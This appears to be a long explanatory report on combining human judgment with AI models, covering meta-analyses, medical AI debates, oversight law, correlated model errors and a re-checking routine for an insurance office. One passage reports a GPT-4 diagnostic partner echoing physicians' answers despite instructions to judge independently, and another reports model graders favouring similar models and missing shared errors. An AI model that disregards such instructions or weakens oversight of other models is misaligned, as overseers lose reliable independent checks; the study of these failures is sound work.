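All of these experiments predate current models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyze experiments with generative AI. By October 26, 2026, the agents had covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers).

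The second comparison relies on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. The agents also included only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to appear, so most of the models tested are probably well behind today's best. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This fits the earlier suggestion about creative work, but those experiments may also have differed from the others in other ways.

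Some researchers think the averages are too pessimistic. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzes the 74 papers from the first review. In most of the studies, participants were never told whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Results were somewhat better in studies that gave this feedback, although the evidence is tentative. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that among only the studies from 2022 and 2023, the review found no overall gain or loss.

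In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with OpenAI's GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. Even on questions GPT-4o could not solve alone, they did better with it than without it, so they weren't just copying its answers. The study attributes these gains to skills such as drawing information out of the AI and checking it for errors. A person who can question a model may get more from it than one who sees only its answer. But a stronger model than GPT-4o would leave people fewer errors to correct.

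### Overriding right answers and approving wrong ones

Suppose the insurance office now shows its clerk the model's answer to every claim. The clerk's final answer is right on 94% of the claims that the model gets right and on 30% of those it gets wrong.

| | Clerk alone | Clerk who sees the model's answer | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 850 claims the model gets right | 700 | 799 | 850 |
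| Right answers on the 150 claims the model gets wrong | 80 | 45 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 84.4% | 85% |

The clerk's accuracy rises by 6.4 points, but the office would do slightly better without the clerk. The clerk overrides 51 right answers and corrects 45 wrong ones, for a net loss of 6 right answers. The clerk also approves 105 wrong answers, including at least 35 that the clerk would have avoided by working alone.

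Only the harmful overrides push accuracy below the model's, but each wrong answer the clerk approves is a missed chance to offset one. If the clerk stopped overriding right answers but corrected the same number of errors as now, accuracy would be 89.5%. If the clerk instead made all 80 corrections again but still overrode 51 right answers, accuracy would be 87.9%.

The two failures need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. Telling the clerk to trust the model more would probably reduce both helpful and harmful overrides. If it halved both, accuracy would rise only to 84.7%, and even a clerk who never overrode the model would just match its 85%. Telling the clerk to be more suspicious would probably increase both kinds of override.

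Both failures occurred in the experiments described earlier. Physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues benefited little from good advice, while physicians in the planted-error trials and raters in the study by Shi and colleagues often accepted bad advice.

A person with fixed habits also becomes less useful as the model improves. Let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and o the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The combination beats the model if and only if

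c / o > a / (1 − a)

For the clerk, the left side is 30/6, or 5, and the right side is 85/15, or about 5.7. The clerk would improve the results of any model that is right less than 83.3% of the time and worsen the results of any more accurate model. If the model were right 99.9% of the time, a clerk who corrected 30% of its errors would make outcomes worse by spoiling more than about 3 in every 10,000 right answers. People may well override a model less often as it improves, so an office should measure c and o again whenever it changes the model.

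### The argument for autonomous medical AI

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, which *JAMA* published in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla apply this reasoning to medicine. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI alone already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic diseases.
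2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it may lose some of their skills.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
4. Physicians who step in to correct AI at these tasks are therefore likely to make care worse.

The essay predicts that autonomous AI will be ready for some medical work, and maybe much of it, by 2030. Emanuel is a bioethicist and a former White House adviser. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes that Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, which Neal Khosla runs. Both Khoslas could profit if hospitals accept the argument, which is a good reason to examine the evidence for each step.

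The evidence that AI matches physicians at specific tasks is strong, but most of it comes from simulations. Google's medical AI, AMIE, interviewed actors playing patients in 159 cases, and physicians rated its medical history-taking favorably 85% of the time, compared with 50% for human physicians. OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so 15.9% of the time on 302 of those cases. In one trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. But adjusting one drug is a much narrower task than diagnosis.

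The step from "better than physicians" to "better than physicians with AI" is more doubtful. The essay supports it with the review by Vaccaro and colleagues and a review of 52 clinical studies, apparently the one whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. That review found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but the two together rarely do better than the better of the two alone. The essay also cites research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even when it is known to be more accurate. It appeared in about 75% of studies and was strongest among experts such as physicians.

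Its other example is chess. An unaided person last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers. But a chess player and a computer can both see the whole board, whereas a patient may tell a doctor something that the AI doesn't know.

Most of this evidence is about assistance, so it has little bearing on merging separate diagnoses with a formula or sending only certain patients to a physician. The third step also depends on the word "consistently". A hospital gains no accuracy by sending some kinds of cases to physicians if AI is better at every kind that anyone can identify in advance. But if AI is better only on average, physicians may still be better at some kinds, as the clerk was at handwritten claims.

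Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that when AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to correct one. The formula above supports this unless doctors are extremely selective about when they overrule it. So the essay is probably right that having a physician approve every answer will lower accuracy where the AI is far ahead. Other ways of combining the two may not lower accuracy, but their gains also shrink as the AI improves. In the fact-checking estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, even the best router added only 0.3 points.

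### A test in a virtual clinic

Emanuel and Baker-Butler cited a study of real patients, *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025), in response to critics who objected that AI had been shown to perform well only on tidy written cases. The study covers 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic in California. Patients first answered about 25 questions in a chat. An AI system then used their answers and medical records to recommend a diagnosis, tests, drugs and referrals. A physician who could look at these recommendations held a video visit and made the decisions.

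Other physicians graded both sets of recommendations. They rated 77.1% of the AI's as optimal, compared with 67.1% of the treating physicians'. If "optimal" and "reasonable" both count as acceptable, the published grades give this joint outcome table:

| | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Both acceptable | 70.9% |
| Only the AI's recommendations acceptable | 15.2% |
| Only the physician's decisions acceptable | 8.3% |
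| Neither acceptable | 5.4% |

In the study, the AI alone did better than physicians alone, but physicians could have corrected more than half of its unacceptable recommendations. Physicians were better at avoiding needless trips to the emergency department and at noticing when patients changed their story. They could also see things on video that were missed in the chat, such as a burst blood vessel in an eye. The AI was better at following guidelines and ordering the right tests. About two-thirds of its net lead came from visits for urinary symptoms, which made up only a fifth of all visits.

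Emanuel and Baker-Butler use the study as evidence that AI beats physicians who have access to its advice. But the physicians had to scroll down to see the recommendations, and nobody knows how many did. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the researchers, calls this the study's "major uncertainty" in Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025). If most physicians never looked, the study compares AI with unaided physicians and can't show what happens when the two work together.

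The comparison may also favor the AI. The graders knew which recommendations came from it, and some of them worked for K Health, the company that built the system and paid for the study. The grading scale rewarded following guidelines, and the developers had built guideline rules into the AI. The researchers chose symptoms on which the AI had done well before. They also left out 133 visits, about a fifth of those with complete records, in which the AI withheld its advice because of low confidence about how urgent the case was. A clinic that relied on the AI for the rest would still have needed physicians for these visits.

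### Whether patients can give AI the facts

Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book about AI in health care, answered the *JAMA* essay. His *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler. Wachter agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when someone has already selected the relevant facts, and that doctors who intervene may sometimes get in the way. His first objection is that patients usually don't know which facts are relevant.

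*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a trial in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of three language models, while others used whatever they would normally use at home. When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than people without them, and they were no better than that group at choosing what to do.

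Accuracy fell at two points. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 66% to 73% of the time, partly because people left out important symptoms. Many people then left the right condition out of their final answer even though the model had mentioned it. The models also made their own errors. When two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

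Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the participants were describing someone else's illness. One participant turned "the worst headache of their life" into a "bad headache", which a real patient would be unlikely to do. Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite AMIE's success at interviewing patients. Their first point is reasonable, but the patients in AMIE's test were actors, who were also describing someone else's illness. The study by Zeltzer and colleagues is better evidence that AI can question real patients, at least about common symptoms.

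The second loss supports the *JAMA* essay, because it happened when people with less medical knowledge than the model had the final say. An AI system that made the decision itself would avoid this loss, although a patient could still ignore the advice. The three models are long out of date, so the trial is a better guide to where conversations go wrong than to how often they would go wrong now.

### What else physicians contribute

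In his second objection, Wachter compares physicians to doormen. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may realize too late that he also hailed taxis, recognized guests and kept intruders away. Wachter now expects AI to learn to pick out the important facts in a messy case. But he thinks the essay gives too little attention to what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and to how much patients will keep valuing that work.

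Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, while physicians make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. They argue that if involving a physician lowers accuracy, the other benefits have to outweigh that loss. That is fair, but a hospital could have a doctor or nurse examine patients, explain the diagnosis and comfort them without the power to change the AI's diagnosis. Wachter's objection is therefore a better argument for keeping people in medicine than for giving them the final say on every diagnosis.

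The American Medical Association wants physicians to keep that authority, and it prefers the term "augmented intelligence". In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), its chief executive, John Whyte, says physicians have to be in the loop. He doubts that people with chest pain want a language model to treat them in the emergency room, and argues that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practicing medicine. These arguments don't address the evidence that physicians can make an AI model's diagnoses less accurate. The association also has an interest in the outcome because it represents physicians.

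Ranji raises a more direct challenge in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*: doing better on measurable tasks doesn't always make patients healthier. In a randomized trial at Kenyan clinics, a language model that advised clinicians improved their records of diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed just as often. The trial shows that an AI system can raise scores without helping patients, which could also happen with an autonomous system. It can't show whether AI alone would have done better, because the clinicians still made the decisions.

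### When some errors cost more than others

As in the umbrella example, the office may need to weight errors by their cost. Suppose the claims that only the clerk gets right are the ones where an error is most expensive, perhaps because they involve fraud by organized groups. Let each of the model's errors on those claims cost k times as much as an error on a claim that only the model gets right. The model alone makes 80 of the expensive errors, while the clerk alone makes 150 of the cheaper ones. The clerk alone is therefore preferable if

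80 × k > 150, or k > 1.875

The office should prefer the clerk, who is less accurate, if the errors that only the clerk avoids are more than about 1.9 times as harmful as the others.

The clerk who sees the model's answers makes 35 expensive errors and 51 cheaper ones. The table gives the total cost of each arrangement, leaving out the 70 claims that the clerk and the model both get wrong, on the assumption that seeing the model's answers doesn't help the clerk with those.

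| Cost of an expensive error (k) | Model alone | Clerk who sees the model's answer | Clerk alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 86 | 150 |
| 2 | 160 | 121 | 150 |
| 3 | 240 | 156 | 150 |

The model alone is cheapest if k is below about 1.1, and the clerk alone is cheapest if k is above about 2.8. Between those values, assistance is cheapest, even though it is less accurate than the model alone.

High stakes don't justify keeping a person in the loop if both kinds of error are equally harmful. If every error were a hundred times as harmful, k would still be 1, and the model alone would still be the best choice. The case for keeping a person depends on whether the person avoids the more serious errors. In the virtual clinic, the graders judged the AI's recommendations potentially harmful in 2.8% of visits and the physicians' decisions in 4.6%. By the published grades, only the AI's advice was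 potentially harmful in about 4 visits, and only the physician's in about 13. These numbers are small and come from graders who knew which decisions were the AI's, but they aren't evidence that the physicians protected better against serious errors.

Very rare errors are harder to assess. If errors on just 4 of the 80 claims that only the clerk gets right would each cost 20 times as much as an ordinary error, the clerk alone is slightly cheaper than the model alone. But an office that finds 4 such errors in 1,000 claims can't tell whether the true rate is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 10 in 1,000. It also can't assume that the clerk will still catch them after seeing the model's answer. An office that keeps a clerk mainly to prevent these errors should collect as many past examples as it can, mix them with ordinary claims, and test whether the clerk catches them when shown the model's wrong answer.

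### Legal duties to keep a person in charge

Sometimes an organization has to involve a person even if this lowers accuracy. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

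The policy researcher Ben Green criticized such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, and that the promise of human oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shift the blame for its errors to the employee who approved them. He proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

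The same problem of blame arises in medicine. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls a question from Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar. If an AI system is right 20 times in a row and a physician learns to trust it, is it fair to sue the physician when it is wrong the next time? Removing the physician doesn't solve this by itself. Epocrates notes that liability rules still assume that a person supervises the AI, and that insurers have no category for paying for care without a clinician.

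Accountability requires someone to answer for a decision, but that person doesn't have to remake it. A hospital or a software company could accept liability for an AI system's errors, just as a manufacturer does for a faulty product. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each answer. The main exception is for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, where two people usually have to confirm a match separately.

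An organization with such a duty can therefore choose, to some extent, how to use its staff. The insurance office could let the clerk reverse any answer or switch the model off, but have the clerk review only appeals, a random sample and the kinds of claim that the clerk judges better than the model. The office should also record how often the clerk's overrides are right. A clerk who corrects 45 errors and introduces 51 would not meet Green's demand for evidence, even with every power that Article 14 lists.

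## Keeping human and model errors independent over time

An insurance office may divide its claims well between a clerk and a model, then find a year later that the division no longer works. Its joint outcome table describes how the two erred when the office measured them. Since then, either may have begun to copy the other, or become better or worse at certain kinds of claim.

### Who answers first

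The obvious way to stop people from copying a model is to have them answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. One group saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The other group wrote their answers first, pasted them into the chat with the case, and could revise them after reading the AI's response.

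| | Average score on written cases |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract's figure of 90% for the AI alone is apparently the median rather than the mean. Both groups did significantly better than physicians without AI, but neither beat the AI alone. The 3-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better. Answering first therefore showed no benefit for physicians and may have made their performance worse.

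One reason may be that the AI copied the physicians. In an exploratory analysis of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of a physician's in 48% of cases when it had seen the physician's list and in 3% when it had not. The AI had instructions to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but they evidently didn't prevent those answers from influencing its list.

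Agreement can mislead when the model copies the person. In the insurance example, the clerk and the model agree on 770 of 1,000 claims and are right on 91% of those. If the model sees the clerk's answers and switches to them in half of the 230 disagreements, regardless of who is right, the two agree on 885 claims but are right on only 84% of them. The oracle ceiling falls from 93% to 85.5% because the model has replaced 75 right answers with the clerk's wrong ones. A manager who saw only the higher agreement rate might think the results had improved.

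This problem is easy to fix in software. The model should receive only the case, in a separate conversation, and neither the person nor the model should see the other's answer until both have answered. Bihorac advises hospitals to ask for a demonstration of this kind before they buy a diagnostic tool, and to look at what happens when the person and the model disagree.

However, people who answer first may still give up a good answer. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then on 60%, 50% and finally none.

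Half of the participants recorded their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Overall, this did not make their final answers more accurate. In the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial judgments had not become less accurate, so many of them must have abandoned right answers for wrong ones. They also lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. Only 6 of the 48 participants said afterwards that they had noticed the AI getting worse. The last block was an odd test, because the researchers also mismatched the sounds and pictures, but people had trouble in the earlier blocks too.

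An older experiment had a better result. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people advice from a simulated AI on replacing high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals. Some people had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These people followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw the advice with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this problem most, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy thinking hard. In a busy office, staff may type in anything to get to the model's answer.

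Even when a first answer doesn't protect the person who gives it, it can reveal that a model is failing. Suppose a physician is right on 75% of yes-or-no cases and makes errors unrelated to the model's. If the model is right on 90% of cases, the two disagree on 30%. If the model's accuracy falls to 50%, they disagree on 50%, and if it falls to zero, they disagree on 75%. A hospital that recorded first answers and tracked the disagreement rate could detect a failure like the one in the heart sound experiment without knowing the right answers.

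### Different information and different roles

Another way to prevent copying is to give the person and the model different jobs. The AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue for this in *Beyond Assistance*, an editorial in *Radiology*. They describe three arrangements. The AI can prepare a case, for example by gathering the patient's history, before a radiologist interprets the image. The radiologist can interpret the image first and leave the draft report to the AI. Or the AI can handle some cases, radiologists can handle others, and the two can work together on the rest. According to *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* in Radiology Business, they expect separate roles to prevent both automation bias and its opposite, automation neglect, or giving the AI's answer too little weight.

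Rajpurkar has also proposed a more specific rule, which *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes. The AI reads the cases it is confident about, and clinicians read the rest and see the AI's answer only when they are unsure. The rule apparently draws on the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance.

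That is good evidence against showing radiologists every prediction, but it doesn't show that separate roles work better. A more cautious review of 21 studies, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026), found that AI performed most consistently as a supervised second reader or a tool for sorting cases, and it recommends that radiologists keep supervising AI. This evidence is weak too, since 18 of the studies used old cases and only one was a randomized trial.

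The review also warns against using an AI's "normal" on its own to rule out serious disease. A "normal" is less reliable when the disease is more common. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones. If 1% of patients are sick, about one "normal" in 900 is wrong. If 20% are sick, about one in 37 is wrong. A hospital that copies a division of roles from a screening program to a clinic for patients with symptoms could therefore miss far more disease, even with the same model.

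Separate roles prevent copying, but a person and a model who read the same image can still make the same errors. Giving them different information can make their errors differ. An office could give a clerk something the model lacks, such as time to phone the customer. This is better than hiding part of the file from the clerk, which would also make the clerk less accurate. If the clerk also needs the model's help, the clerk is less likely to repeat the model's errors when given its evidence without its verdict.

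### Whether a second model can replace the person

A second model costs less than a person, but language models tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Wrong answers matched more often when the models came from the same company. They also matched more often the more accurate the two models were, even if they came from different companies.

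*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The researchers also had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. One version of Alibaba's Qwen marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Meta model's, although the Meta model was more accurate. A model that checks another model is therefore likely to miss the errors they share.

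To find out how much a panel of models is worth, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind cannot raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. For panels of ten people, it was between 4.0 and 5.8 on Kohli's three sets of questions. That comparison favors people, because the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people and Kohli simulated the panels from those same opinions. The error rate for unanimous verdicts is more useful in practice. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so an office that sends people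 only the cases on which its models disagree will miss these errors.

Majority votes can also do worse than the best model. On a test of Colombian law, the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the wrong models usually chose the same wrong answer, so it could get more votes than the right one.

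The gain from any rule that picks one of the models' answers also depends on how often all the models are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed 17. An estimate based on the average correlation between pairs of models was about 7. Some of the 17 may be errors in the answer key or the automatic grading, since the strongest of these models rarely fail such problems. Still, an office can better judge what a group of models will miss by counting the cases they all get wrong than by relying on pairwise correlations.

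Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the share of false claims that both accept is 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this share to 8.2%, while instead reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. In tests of 15 open models, pairs from different families had a lower correlation (0.26 instead of 0.36), but the share that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgments, the share rose slightly. The same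 arithmetic applies to people, so a checker who thinks very differently from the model but is often wrong may not reduce shared errors either.

In Tan and colleagues' study of fake photographs, the four models' errors were strongly correlated with one another and largely unrelated to people's. But people were right only 64.8% of the time, and their guesses on the hardest fakes did not help correct the models.

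A second model can probably replace someone who only rereads what the first model has read, but it can't replace someone who examines the patient or phones the customer. For roles between these two, the office can add the second model to its joint outcome table. If that model is right on 45 of the 80 claims where the clerk corrects the first model, only the clerk corrects the other 35, and the office can decide whether correcting that 3.5% of claims is worth a salary. Prompting one model to disagree with another is unlikely to be a substitute, since such prompts have rarely made models err differently from people.

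### How a sound division decays

People who rarely judge a case unaided may get worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), which studied four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system that points out possible polyps. In the three months before the centers introduced the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the share fell to 22.4% in colonoscopies they performed without the AI.

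The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. The patients may have differed, and critics pointed out that the doctors' workload had grown, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. The study covers 795 colonoscopies before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, with and without it. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies with AI, which is also below the earlier unaided rate. Either the doctors lost so much skill in three months that the AI made up for only part of it, or other conditions had changed. The second explanation seems at least as likely to me, but the study is a good reason to keep measuring what people can do unaided.

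How people use a model may affect what they learn. Bihorac describes a preprint by Fan and colleagues on fourth-year medical students in China. One group could ask an AI for answers, another had an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning, and a third had no AI. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, 24.6% of the students who had started with reasoning prompts solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers and 9% of those without AI. This suggests that practice without help isn't necessarily the best way to preserve skill, but it rests on a single case, and about a fifth of the students were missing from the analysis. Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026) suggest in *Chest auscultation* that physicians listening to hearts and lungs compare the AI's interpretation with what they heard themselves, though this is their opinion and not a tested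 method.

A person can also stay skilled but lose their independence by learning the job from the same models the office uses. A new clerk who asks a chatbot to explain every difficult claim may start to make the same mistakes as the chatbot, even on claims the clerk later judges alone.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this effect among forecasters on Metaculus. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro then tested whether the crowd's forecasts had moved toward the models' on 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The forecasts had moved closer, but no more than one would expect from a crowd that was learning what would happen.

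This is weak evidence that chatbots don't make people's errors more like the models'. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after February 1, 2023, when few people could have relied on chatbots for long, and it used newer models than the one those forecasters could consult. Spiro also found that the crowd's errors resembled the models' even before ChatGPT existed, perhaps because the models learned from human writing. Some of the overlap may therefore come from people influencing models, not the reverse.

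Model updates can ruin a division overnight. Under the office's earlier rule, the clerk decides 200 handwritten claims, with 165 right, and the model decides 800 typed ones. Suppose an update makes the model much better at handwriting and slightly worse at typed claims:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Model right on handwritten claims | 125 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Model right on typed claims | 725 of 800 | 700 of 800 |
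| Accuracy of the model alone | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| Accuracy with the clerk deciding handwritten claims | 89.0% | 86.5% |

The new model is better overall, but the office's results get worse if the office keeps the old rule. The office would now do better without the clerk. It would not learn of the problem from the developer's announcement of higher accuracy or from the clerk's unchanged performance.

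### A routine for re-checking

The person who works with the model is badly placed to notice such changes, as the heart sound experiment showed. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers monitor the AI as well, because they can see patterns across many patients. The insurance office could do this as follows:

1. **Blind samples.** Each month, it draws 100 claims at random, including claims that the model would normally decide alone. The clerk and the model judge them separately, and an auditor checks the disagreements and some of the agreements. These claims also give the clerk regular practice without the model.
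2. **Known test cases.** The office keeps 400 old claims with confirmed answers, half of them handwritten, and adds examples of the rare errors that would cost it most. It runs every new version of the model on them before using it, and does the same after changing the prompt. It also slips some into the clerk's ordinary work. It replaces part of the set each year, in case the clerk remembers the answers or the claims end up in a model's training data.
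3. **Opposite questions.** It asks the model in separate conversations whether a claim is valid and whether the same claim is invalid. If the model answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong, and no auditor is needed to establish that. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs like this to find a minimum rate of shared errors. A model that is consistently wrong will pass, so this test can reveal a problem but can't rule one out.
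4. **A rule for changing the division.** The office decides in advance what result would make it reassign a kind of claim, so that nobody can explain away an unwelcome result.

For the last step, let b be the number of disagreements in which the model is right and c the number in which the clerk is right. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the office can reassign a kind of claim when the side that doesn't currently decide it is ahead by more than

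2√(b + c)

Suppose the updated model and the clerk disagree on 39 of the 200 handwritten test claims, and the model is right on 27 of those and the clerk on 12. The model's lead of 15 is above the threshold of about 12.5. If the two were equally good, luck would produce a gap as large as the threshold, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. The office should therefore give handwritten claims to the model.

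A better threshold for the monthly samples is 3√(b + c). Applying the lower threshold to a new sample every month gives almost an even chance of at least one false alarm a year, compared with about 3% for the higher one. The monthly samples will be slow to show who should decide handwritten claims, because 100 random claims include only about 20 handwritten ones, with perhaps four disagreements among them. The test cases are therefore the better guide after an update, but the monthly samples can reveal new kinds of claim that the test cases don't cover.

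The disagreement rate gives an earlier warning. If it is normally 23%, a rise to 36% or a fall to 10% in one month's sample is very unlikely to be due to chance. A rise may mean the model has failed or the claims have changed. A fall may be good news, but it may also mean the clerk has found a way to see the model's answers or has learned to judge as the model does. After a fall, the auditor should therefore check more of the claims on which the clerk and the model agree.

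Rare and expensive errors need a stricter rule, because waiting for a statistically clear result could cost too much. If a new version fails even one test case for these errors that the old version passed, the office should keep the old version until someone finds out why. If the developer has withdrawn the old version, the clerk should handle claims of that kind in the meantime, provided the clerk passes the same test.
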